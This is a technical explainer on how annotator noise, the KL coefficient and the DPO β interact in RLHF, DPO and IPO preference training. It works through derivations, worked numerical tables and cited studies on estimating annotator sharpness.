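# How the scale of the preference model and the source of preference data affect alignment training

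## What the scale of a preference model is and how it reaches the policy

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to answer people well. In the second stage, preference training, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward the kind people chose. The older standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

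Both methods rest on an assumption about how people choose, which includes a scale for how reliably a better response beats a worse one. The usual convention sets this scale to 1 and drops it from the formulas, but the scale still affects how far training moves the model. That distance also depends on who wrote the responses and who judged them.

### A comparison and the model behind it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on responses from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. An annotator picks one response. The training data then records the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l (w and l for winner and loser),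 but not how much better the preferred response was.

To turn such records into something a computer can optimise, the standard approach supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is, which nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links rewards to choices. Leaving out the prompt, which is the same for both responses:

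P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( b · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring y₁ equal b times the difference in reward, where b is the annotator sharpness. At b = 0, annotators choose at random. If two responses differ in reward by 1, annotators pick the better one 62% of the time at b = 0.5, 73% at b = 1, and 99% at b = 5.

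This formula follows from a model of annotator noise. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) assumes that an annotator's impression of each response is its reward plus an independent random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution with scale s_a, so the probability that the true reward gap exceeds this difference is σ(gap / s_a). Annotator sharpness b is therefore 1/s_a, the inverse of the noise scale. If the errors are Gaussian instead, the same reasoning gives the Thurstone model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve.

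### Fitting rewards, and what the data cannot settle

Developers estimate rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With b set to 1, each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). This loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores both responses equally, 0.13 when it scores the winner 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores the winner 2 lower.

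The reward model is usually a pre-trained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues note that if the reward is a weighted sum of the features the network computes (4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA 7B), fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

Comparisons leave two things about the rewards undetermined. One is their level, which is harmless because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this shift also doesn't change the choice probabilities or the policy that training produces.

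The other is their size, which does matter. Doubling every reward and halving b leaves the product b · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] unchanged, so every choice probability and the likelihood of any dataset, however large, also stay the same. A 73% preference fits a reward gap of 1 with b = 1, a gap of 0.5 with b = 2, and a gap of 10 with b = 0.1 equally well. More labels of the same kind will not help determine the size, because each carries information only about the product.

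So b has no value at all until someone fixes a unit for reward. There are several ways to do that:

- Set b = 1. Reward is then in units of log-odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73% preference by definition. This is the convention in the DPO paper and in most RLHF work. (Some RLHF pipelines also centre the rewards so that they average zero. That fixes the level and leaves the size alone.)
- Fix the size of the rewards by construction. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer how much a user cares about each of several known quality scores. They require the weights to sum to 1 and rescale the score differences so that no weighted difference exceeds 1. The sharpness then becomes something they can estimate. They also need it: with b stuck at 1, their model could never express a preference stronger than 73%.
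- Bound the rewards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every user's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1, so b is the largest log-odds any user could show between two responses.

The third option gives only a lower bound on b, because users with b = 2 whose utilities span the whole interval choose exactly like users with b = 4 whose utilities span half of it. Finding the exact value of b also requires assuming that some user's utilities reach both ends of the interval.

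### From rewards to a policy

A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is a policy, written π(y|x). Preference training starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after a round of supervised training on good example responses. Simply maximising the reward would be a mistake. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and a policy that wanders far from them can collect high scores for bad text. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore charges a price for moving away:

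maximise (average of r(x, y) over responses from π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Divide the objective by −λ, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/λ. Now define a new policy:

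π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Written in terms of π_opt, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the best policy.

Training multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

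The unit of reward matters here because the policy depends on r/λ. Doubling the rewards without changing λ produces a different policy from the same comparisons. In ordinary two-stage RLHF, a reward model fitted with the annotators' sharpness fixed at 1 learns b·r instead of r if their actual sharpness is b. Applying a KL coefficient of c to the learned rewards then gives the policy π_ref · exp(b·r/c), normalized, which is the optimum for the true reward r with a KL coefficient of λ = c/b. An engineer who wants a coefficient of λ on the true reward therefore needs to set c = λb. The same product, λb, appears in DPO.

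### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO runs the formula for π_opt backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = λ log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and λ log Z(x) is the same in both. Subtracting removes it:

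r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = λΔ

where Δ = log[π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The quantity Δ is the margin: how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Put λΔ into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the reward difference:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(b · λΔ) = σ(βΔ), with β = λb

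One step remains. Nobody has π_opt, so DPO substitutes the policy in training, a neural network with adjustable parameters. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this step as an approximation of the ideal policy by a parameterised one. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under that policy, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

No reward model appears in it, and training needs no fresh samples from the policy.

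The derivation's proof of the optimum assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which a real network only approximates. The link between reward and policy does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out, so it can be combined with a different model of how people choose. Kruzhilov uses the Thurstone model and gets the same loss with the same β, except that the normal cumulative distribution function replaces the sigmoid.

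Rafailov and colleagues fix b at 1, which makes β equal to λ, and this is why engineers commonly describe β as the strength of the KL penalty. Kruzhilov keeps the noise scale in and writes β = λ/s_a, which is the same thing as λb. The DPO coefficient is then one number doing the work of two. The default in the original paper is β = 0.1. That could be a KL coefficient of 0.1 and annotators with b = 1, or a coefficient of 0.05 and annotators twice as sharp. Both descriptions produce the same training run. Trying out many values of β cannot reveal which is right, since the loss contains only the product. (β also multiplies the gradients, which complicates matters in a real run.)

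For a given penalty on divergence, sharper annotators call for a larger β, which may be surprising because better data would seem to require less caution. A perfect fit makes the margin Δ equal to the log-odds of the annotators' choices divided by β. Sharp annotators produce lopsided votes even when one response is only slightly better, and a larger β keeps those votes from producing a large margin in the policy.

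### Three meanings of β

Papers use β inconsistently, for the KL coefficient, the coefficient in the DPO loss, or the annotators' inverse temperature, which this report calls b. "Temperature" is also ambiguous. In physics and statistics, a higher temperature means more randomness, but Gölz and colleagues use the word for their β, which makes choices less random as it rises. The code in the original DPO paper describes its β as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses β for the KL coefficient and separately gives annotators a "temperature of 2" in the ordinary sense, which halves their b.

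Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss grows with β, which in their theorem measures how sharply annotators distinguish between responses. A reader who knows β from DPO, where it sets the strength of the KL penalty, would misread the result as a warning against a heavy penalty.

| Work | Its symbol | Meaning in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | β | λ and β at once, because b = 1 |
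| Shirali and colleagues | β | λ (also β, when b = 1) |
| Shirali and colleagues | "temperature of 2" | b = 1/2 |
| Gölz and colleagues | β, "temperature" | b |
| Gölz and colleagues | τ | an upper limit on the KL divergence, in place of a price |
| Kruzhilov | λ, β, s_a | λ, β, 1/b |
| Liu and colleagues | τ | λ |
| Shen and colleagues | τ | 1/b |
| Shen and colleagues | λ | weights for merging models, unrelated to KL |
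| *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* | λ | e^r, the "strength" of a response |

From here on, b is always the annotators' sharpness, λ the KL coefficient and β the DPO coefficient, whatever the original authors wrote.

### Whose responses, and whose judgements

The responses in a preference pair are drawn from the sampling distribution, μ. Comparisons are on-policy when the model being trained wrote both responses, and off-policy when something else did. The PRISM pair above is off-policy for any model other than the two that wrote it.

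Preference datasets differ in how closely their responses match what the model being trained would produce, as the experiments in the DPO paper show. In principle, the method samples both responses from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues did this for a film-review task, sampling four completions for each of 25,000 prompts from their own starting model and labelling preferences with a sentiment classifier. For summarising Reddit posts, they reused human judgements that other researchers had gathered on a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used about 170,000 conversations released by the AI company Anthropic, with responses from a large model whose identity they did not know. They had no matching reference policy for this data, so they made one by training an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate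 it. Even the film-review data was on-policy only at the start, because the policy changes during training while the pairs stay fixed.

The sampling distribution μ does not appear in the derivation. It has no effect if a single reward governs every choice according to the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover every response in unlimited quantity, because how often a pair comes up has no bearing on how people judge it. It matters when either condition fails. With limited data, rewards for responses unlike any in the dataset are extrapolations. When annotators disagree with one another, no single reward fits them all. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO then ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability of beating a response drawn from μ, so the sampling distribution affects the outcome even with infinite data.

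One kind of shift is a mismatch between μ and the model's own responses. A second, independent kind arises when the annotators differ from the people the model will serve. A developer can collect perfectly on-policy pairs and have them judged by people whose needs are quite different from those of the eventual users, and drawing new samples from the model will not fix that. Much of the theory on disagreement excludes this second shift by assumption. Gölz and colleagues, for instance, draw their annotators at random from the same population whose average utility they measure.

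New annotators can change the rewards, because they want different things, or they can change only b. Suppose a company replaces hurried crowd workers with careful ones who have the same tastes. The new votes are more lopsided, so under the convention b = 1 every difference in quality appears to have grown. Training with the old β will then move the policy further than before, even though the annotators' tastes are the same.

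## Calculating how far a given setting moves the policy

For any pair of responses, the annotators' votes and the DPO coefficient β together determine where training would end if it ran to completion. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer y₁ to y₂, and let Δ be the margin of y₁ over y₂. Over many labels, the average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

The slope of this expression with respect to Δ is β[σ(βΔ) − p], which is zero only when σ(βΔ) = p. At the optimum, then, βΔ equals the log-odds of the votes, log[p/(1 − p)]. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the odds rule:

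π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training multiplies the odds between two responses by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β.

For the rule to hold for every pair, the votes must be consistent with one another. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the log-odds must sum to zero around any three responses, which happens exactly when the votes follow a Bradley-Terry model. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 each time, so the odds of A over C must be 2.25, meaning 69% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of rewards fits all three votes, and DPO can only approximate them, however large the network.

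The table gives the factor for several vote shares.

| Share preferring y₁ | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

If a policy starts out equally likely to produce either response, training at β = 1 leads it to produce them in proportion to the votes. At the default of β = 0.1, a 60–40 split in the votes becomes odds of 58 to 1 in favor of the more popular response.

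Even the largest factors can come from modest changes in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), because they apply to the probability of a whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. For example, raising the probability of each token in a 200-token response by about 12% makes the whole response 3.5 billion times as likely.

The factor is also only a change relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy produces y₂ a thousand times as often as y₁, a factor of 58 still leaves y₂ about 17 times as likely as y₁. Wills and colleagues add that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction, with the lost probability going to responses that nobody compared.

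### When the assumed sharpness is wrong

The odds rule needs only the votes and β. An engineer often starts with something else: a KL coefficient λ to apply to the true reward, and a belief about how sharp the annotators are. Call that belief b_assumed, so that the engineer sets β = λ · b_assumed. If the annotators' actual sharpness is b, their odds between two responses are exp(b · gap), where the gap is the difference in reward. Raising this to the power 1/β gives

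factor = exp( b · gap / (λ · b_assumed) ) = exp( gap / λ_eff ), with λ_eff = λ · b_assumed / b

If the assumed annotator sharpness is correct, b cancels and the factor is exp(gap/λ), as intended in RLHF. If it is wrong, the policy is the same one that the correct sharpness and a KL coefficient of λ_eff would have produced. For example, assuming annotators are twice as sharp as they are has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient.

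This equivalence is exact if all annotators share one reward and one sharpness, the data are unlimited, and the policy can be any distribution. Real training runs stop early, and then a smaller β does not always move the policy further. The equivalence also holds for two-stage RLHF if the reward model uses the same wrong sharpness. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever some set of finite rewards minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, even if the annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

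Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.5, and the engineer wants λ = 0.1 and assumes b = 1, which gives β = 0.1. The values in the last column below hold if these are the only two responses and the reference policy produces them equally often.

| True sharpness b | Votes for the better response | λ_eff | Factor | How often the policy gives the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.2 | 12 | 7.6% |
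| 1 (as assumed) | 62% | 0.1 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.05 | 22,026 | 0.005% |

If annotators are half as sharp as assumed, the factor falls from the intended 148 to about 12, and users see the worse response roughly eleven times as often as the engineer planned.

The size of the error depends on the reward gap, because the wrong belief raises the intended factor to the power b/b_assumed. For a gap of 0.05, the intended factor is 1.6 and the actual one is 1.3, a difference few people would notice. For a gap of 1, the intended factor is 22,026 and the actual one is 148. Even this difference may be hard to see in samples if the better response was already more likely under the reference policy, since either factor makes the worse one rare. It shows up when the worse response was much more likely under the reference policy.

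### When only the top response matters

A wrong sharpness does not change the order in which training favours responses. Whatever positive value λ_eff takes, the response with the highest reward gets the largest factor, followed by the second highest, and so on. (This can fail when annotators disagree with one another.)

A scale error can still change which response the policy makes more probable, because the policy's probabilities also depend on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse response 50 times as probable as the better one. The intended factor of 148 would make the better response about 3 times as probable as the worse one, but the actual factor of 12 leaves the worse one about 4 times as probable. A developer who always takes the policy's most probable response would therefore get the worse response solely because of the scale error.

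Some systems avoid this by generating several candidates and returning the one that the reward model scores highest. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which candidate scores highest, so a wrong sharpness doesn't affect what these systems return.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies how much data it takes to identify the best response. The measure is temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward instead of the truly best one. Earlier theoretical results showed that the gap between the whole policy and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n comparisons. Kang proves that temperature-zero regret shrinks exponentially in n when the comparisons come from the reference policy. If the developer instead keeps collecting comparisons from the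 updated policy, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs.

The proofs assume that the true reward is among those the model can fit, and that the best response always beats the second-best by at least some minimum reward. The exponential learning result depends heavily on the second assumption, since learning that fast is plausible only if there are no near-ties. Kang's simulation uses a problem found by searching through random candidates until one had a gap of at least 0.2. It has six possible responses and a minimum gap of 0.27 between the best two. Over 50 runs for each of three KL coefficients, the regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100.

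Kang does not test a wrong scale, because the simulated annotators and the fitted model both have b = 1. Arithmetic shows that rescaling leaves the winner unchanged, but noisier annotators produce smaller gaps in log-odds, so the developer needs more comparisons to tell the top two responses apart. The fitted model must also be able to represent the rescaled rewards. Kang's simulation restricts every weight to between 0 and 1, and annotators with b = 2 could require weights outside that range.

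The same reasoning applies to DPO if the developer ranks candidates by π(y)/π_ref(y), the ratio used in place of the reward. If the developer ranks them by π(y) instead, the ranking again depends on the reference policy and therefore on the scale.

### Unanimous labels and IPO

The odds rule fails at p = 1 because the annotators' odds are infinite, and so is any positive power of them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then never produces the losing response, whatever the KL coefficient. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. At β = 0.1, it is 0.31 when the margin is 10 and 0.007 when the margin is 50. Raising β slows the margin's growth but does not limit it.

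Unanimity is common in preference data, even where people disagree, because most pairs get very few labels. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three annotators will unanimously choose it about half the time, and with only one annotator the label is always unanimous. As a result, p is 0 or 1 for nearly every pair in the data, and a response that appears once and loses has no win to offset the loss.

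In practice, developers stop training long before the margins become infinite, and a network that shares its parameters across prompts cannot fit every pair independently. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF has a further safeguard, because regularisation keeps the reward model's rewards finite even when fitting unanimous labels would also require infinite ones. If every reward lies between −B and B, the KL-penalised optimum cannot change any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(2B/λ). This limit does not apply to DPO, which has no reward model.

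Their remedy, IPO (identity preference optimisation), replaces the log-odds with something bounded. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, which rewards small gains near certainty very heavily: going from 99% to 99.9% adds slightly more log-odds than going from 50% to 90%. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself:

maximise (average probability that a response from π beats one from μ) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

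Here μ is the sampling distribution, as before. The resulting training loss for each labelled pair is

loss = (Δ − 1/(2λ))²

The loss pulls the margin toward a fixed target and penalises overshooting it. With λ = 0.1 the target is 5, so even a unanimous pair gets a factor of only 148. (This λ is the price of divergence in units of win probability, so the same number does not mean the same thing in IPO and RLHF.)

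Suppose the reference policy and μ both produce two responses, y₁ and y₂, half the time each, and everyone prefers y₁. DPO's optimum is to give y₁ every time, for any β. IPO's optimum depends on how often each response beats a random draw from μ. Comparing a response with itself counts as an even match, so y₁ wins with probability 3/4 and y₂ with probability 1/4. IPO's optimum therefore gives y₁ with probability σ(0.5/λ), so the penalty controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The probability is 99% at λ = 0.1, 62% at λ = 1 and 51% at λ = 10.

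When votes are split in this two-response case, the IPO margin is (p − 0.5)/λ. At λ = 0.1, a 60% vote gives a factor of 2.7 and a 90% vote a factor of 55, while DPO at β = 0.1 gives 58 and 3.5 billion. Noisier annotators still pull p toward one half under IPO, so the policy moves less. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.5, halving the annotators' sharpness lowers IPO's factor from 3.4 to 1.9. The effect of noise is smaller than under DPO mainly because IPO moves the policy less in the first place.

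The experiments behind IPO are very small. In one, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on three responses, with one label for each pair, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on the top response at every penalty coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They left tests on language models to future work.

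IPO also controls less than its objective suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss restrains the ratio between two responses' probabilities but does not keep each probability close to its reference value. The appendix to the IPO paper gives an example with three possible responses, where annotators compare only the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

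### Why near-unanimous preferences make predictions fragile

Preferences close to 0 or 1 cause trouble even when they are not unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ask what happens when a preference model has learned about responses i and k, and about k and j, and must predict the vote between i and j. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add along the chain, so the two known preferences determine the third:

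p_ij = 1 / ( 1 + [(1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj)] / [p_ik · p_kj] )

The rate at which p_ij changes with p_ik is

p_kj(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik + p_kj − 2·p_ik·p_kj − 1)²

This rate can be arbitrarily large when one known preference is near 1 and the other is near 0. Their log-odds are then large in magnitude and nearly cancel, so the prediction depends on a small difference between two poorly measured numbers.

In their example, the data give p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02, and the rate at these values is about 22. Two trained models each miss p_ik by about one percentage point, with one learning 0.9801 and the other 0.9999. The first predicts that 50% of votes will favor i over j, and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second, but its formula gives 0.995.) Training does little to prevent such errors because, against a true preference of 0.99, they add only about 0.003 and 0.036 to the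 average loss, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. But under the odds rule with β = 0.1, the difference between the two models would change the policy's odds by a factor of about 10²³.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained language models behave this way, using datasets of preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, the second beat the third in 0 to 100% depending on the dataset, and no example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO at β = 0.1 and then asked it 200 times which animal it preferred. Its preference between the first and third animals jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B, another open model, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second in 50% of comparisons instead of 99%, the model's preference between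 the first and third animals roughly tracked its preference between the second and third.

These results only partly support the formula. Some of the jumps occurred outside the regions where it predicts high sensitivity, which Xu and Kankanhalli attribute to possible model biases and optimisation difficulties. The choice of β probably also contributed. They measured how often the policy named each animal, and under the odds rule at β = 0.1, a shift in the votes from 40% to 60% moves the policy's odds from 1-to-58 to 58-to-1. A steep jump could therefore appear even if no preference in the data was nearly unanimous.

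Their test of a reward model avoids this complication, because no policy comes between the scores and the predictions. They used Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and a prompt asking for a poison that would make someone ill. One response asked why the user wanted to know. A second asked the same thing and added that the assistant was not sure it wanted to tell. Against a long, harmful answer, these responses had win probabilities of 99.9% and 98.2%. Against a shorter harmful answer, the probabilities were 95% and 44%, so adding one hesitant sentence made the model score the harmful answer above the refusal. The researchers wrote the variants to produce this result, so it shows that such reversals can occur, but not how often.

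Strong preferences are common in some reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on 8,552 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data and converted the score differences to probabilities with b fixed at 1. One, from Nvidia, gave the preferred response a probability of at least 99% in 21% of cases, while the other, a smaller model from the OpenAssistant project, did so in 2%. Both models scored the same responses, so the dataset's annotators cannot account for the difference. An engineer who swapped one model for the other and kept the same KL coefficient could get a very different policy.

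The fragility comes with the Bradley-Terry assumption, so reducing it has drawbacks. Weakening strong preferences makes predictions steadier but understates how firmly people reject some responses. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest accepting the fragility for models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and weakening strong preferences for general-purpose ones. They also prove that rankings of three or more responses, fitted with the Plackett-Luce model (an extension of Bradley-Terry to longer lists), have smaller regions of high sensitivity, though such rankings cost more to collect than pairwise choices.

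## Estimating how noisy the annotators are

Setting β = λ · b_assumed requires a value for b, the annotators' sharpness. Ordinary preference data can't provide this value because they determine only the product of sharpness and the reward gap. Every method of estimating b therefore also needs extra labels, a fixed unit for reward, a reward the trainer already knows, or a second kind of feedback.

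### Repeating labels and fixing the unit

Collecting many labels on the same pair still doesn't determine b, but it lets us compare two groups of annotators without a unit for reward. If crowd workers split 62 to 38 on a pair and trained raters split 73 to 27, the log-odds are 0.49 and 0.99. The trained raters are then about twice as sensitive to the difference in reward, provided both groups want the same things from a response.

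Estimating how noisy the annotators are takes many labels. If 15 of 20 annotators choose the first response, the 95% confidence interval for the log-odds runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, and narrowing it to between 0.9 and 1.3 takes about 500 labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that could use repeated annotations of a pair, but it notes that such data are hard to collect and does not use them.

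Votes from different people also mix noise with disagreement. A 70% vote can mean that everyone picks the better response 70% of the time, or that 70% of people always prefer one response and 30% always prefer the other. Asking the same person twice can distinguish these cases, though people may remember their first answer.

Shen and colleagues fix the unit of reward, so they can estimate sharpness from single labels on different pairs, without repeats. But their method also rescales the score differences within each pair, so a pair of nearly identical responses counts the same as a pair that is far apart. The estimated b therefore describes sharpness only on rescaled pairs.

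Here too, a few labels provide little information. In simulations where the users followed the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals for b times the users' weights on the quality scores were well calibrated, containing the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. However, intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so even 25 comparisons had barely reduced the uncertainty.

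### Calibrating on a known reward

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), a robotics paper, is the most thorough study of how much a good estimate of sharpness helps. The trainer tells a person exactly what to aim for, so the reward is known and only the person's sharpness, b, is unknown. Maximum likelihood then finds the b that makes the person's choices most probable, and the trainer keeps that value when learning what the person really wants. For language models, the equivalent would be asking annotators to judge responses by a rubric with known scores. The method requires a separate round of labelling and assumes that people are as sharp when they apply someone else's criteria as when they apply their own.

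The experiments use a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. A reward function gives each colour a value, and the system has to infer those values from feedback of three kinds:

- demonstrations, in which the person steers through the grid
- comparisons between two routes
- emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt a moving robot.

Each simulated person gave 20 pieces of feedback for calibration, five on each of four known rewards, then five more on the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted b with a default of b = 1 and with the true value. They measured regret, scaled so that 0 means acting as well as someone who knows the reward and 1 means acting at random.

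When people were much noisier than the default value of b implied, fitting b gave clearly lower regret than using the default, and nearly the same regret as using the true value. When people were less noisy than the default implied, using it did little harm. The paper therefore recommends underestimating b rather than overestimating it when a good estimate isn't available.

A small user study tested this on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and the researchers calibrated b on four rewards and tested on the fifth. Fitting b helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard by having the controls slip. It made no real difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Comparisons are the kind of feedback that preference training uses, so the human evidence for estimating b is weakest there.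 (Choosing between two coloured routes is also much easier than choosing between two long essays.)

The largest gain in the user study came when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. This requires estimating a separate b for each kind and assuming that the same reward explains all of them. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were noisy, even with the same b for both. A noisy demonstrator can make many choices that reveal little, whereas the system can pick two routes that differ in a useful way. When people were less noisy, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons.

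### Why overestimating sharpness did harm

In the earlier calculation, underestimating annotator noise raised the effective KL coefficient and kept the policy close to the reference. In the grid experiments, the same mistake did the most damage. The results differ because the grid experiments fix the size of the reward by making every candidate a list of four numbers whose squares sum to 1.

An ordinary reward model can compensate for a wrong value of b by rescaling its rewards. If the size of the reward is fixed, the model can only account for surprising choices by changing which colours count as good, and with little data those choices may just be mistakes.

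Ghosal and colleagues prove that the system becomes more certain about which reward is right as the assumed b grows. They also prove that if a person picks an option that is worse by some gap, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−b_assumed · gap), so one mistake counts heavily against that reward. Their further proposition, that the true reward is always a maximum-likelihood estimate when people choose perfectly, is too strong, because at any finite b above zero, a correct choice between two close options is more likely under a reward with a larger gap than under the true reward.

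The two settings diverge in a small example. Response A is better than response B by 1, and the annotators' true sharpness is 0.5, so each picks A 62% of the time. With five labels, the majority favours B 28% of the time. Suppose three annotators choose B and two choose A. One trainer knows that the gap is exactly 1 but initially considers either response equally likely to be the better one. After seeing these labels, this trainer puts the odds that B is better at exp(b_assumed) and uses the average gap under that belief. Another trainer estimates the gap from the data, as in ordinary DPO. Both want λ = 0.1. The factors below are how much training multiplies the odds of B, the worse response.

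| Assumed sharpness | Belief that B is better, gap fixed at 1 | Factor for B, gap fixed | Factor for B, gap free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 62% | 12 | 3,325 |
| 1 | 73% | 102 | 58 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 19,000 | 2.25 |

When the gap is fixed, overestimating sharpness turns a narrow, mistaken vote into near certainty, and the policy moves far in the wrong direction. The same overestimate makes the policy move too little if the gap is free. Using the correct sharpness doesn't prevent the error in the last column, because maximum likelihood treats a 3–2 vote as the true preference rate. With 500 labels instead of five, the majority would almost never be wrong, so overconfidence about which response is better would do little harm.

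So the advice to err on the low side when choosing b_assumed does not apply to DPO, where a lower b_assumed gives a lower β and lets the policy move further from the reference model. The advice does apply to methods that fix the size of rewards, including those that fix it to estimate b. It partly applies to strongly regularised reward models.

Even in the grid experiments, underestimating sharpness made the inferred values less accurate. Regret does not capture this error, because the resulting behaviour was about as good. Such errors do not affect an agent that simply maximises reward if they leave the best route unchanged, but they do affect a language model trained with a KL penalty, because its policy depends on the size of the rewards.

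### Which errors about people are tolerable

A model of human choice can be wrong about more than sharpness. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a nearly correct model does not, in general, guarantee a nearly correct reward. For any assumed model and any dataset of actions from a continuous range, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence. The recorded actions are this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest error possible.

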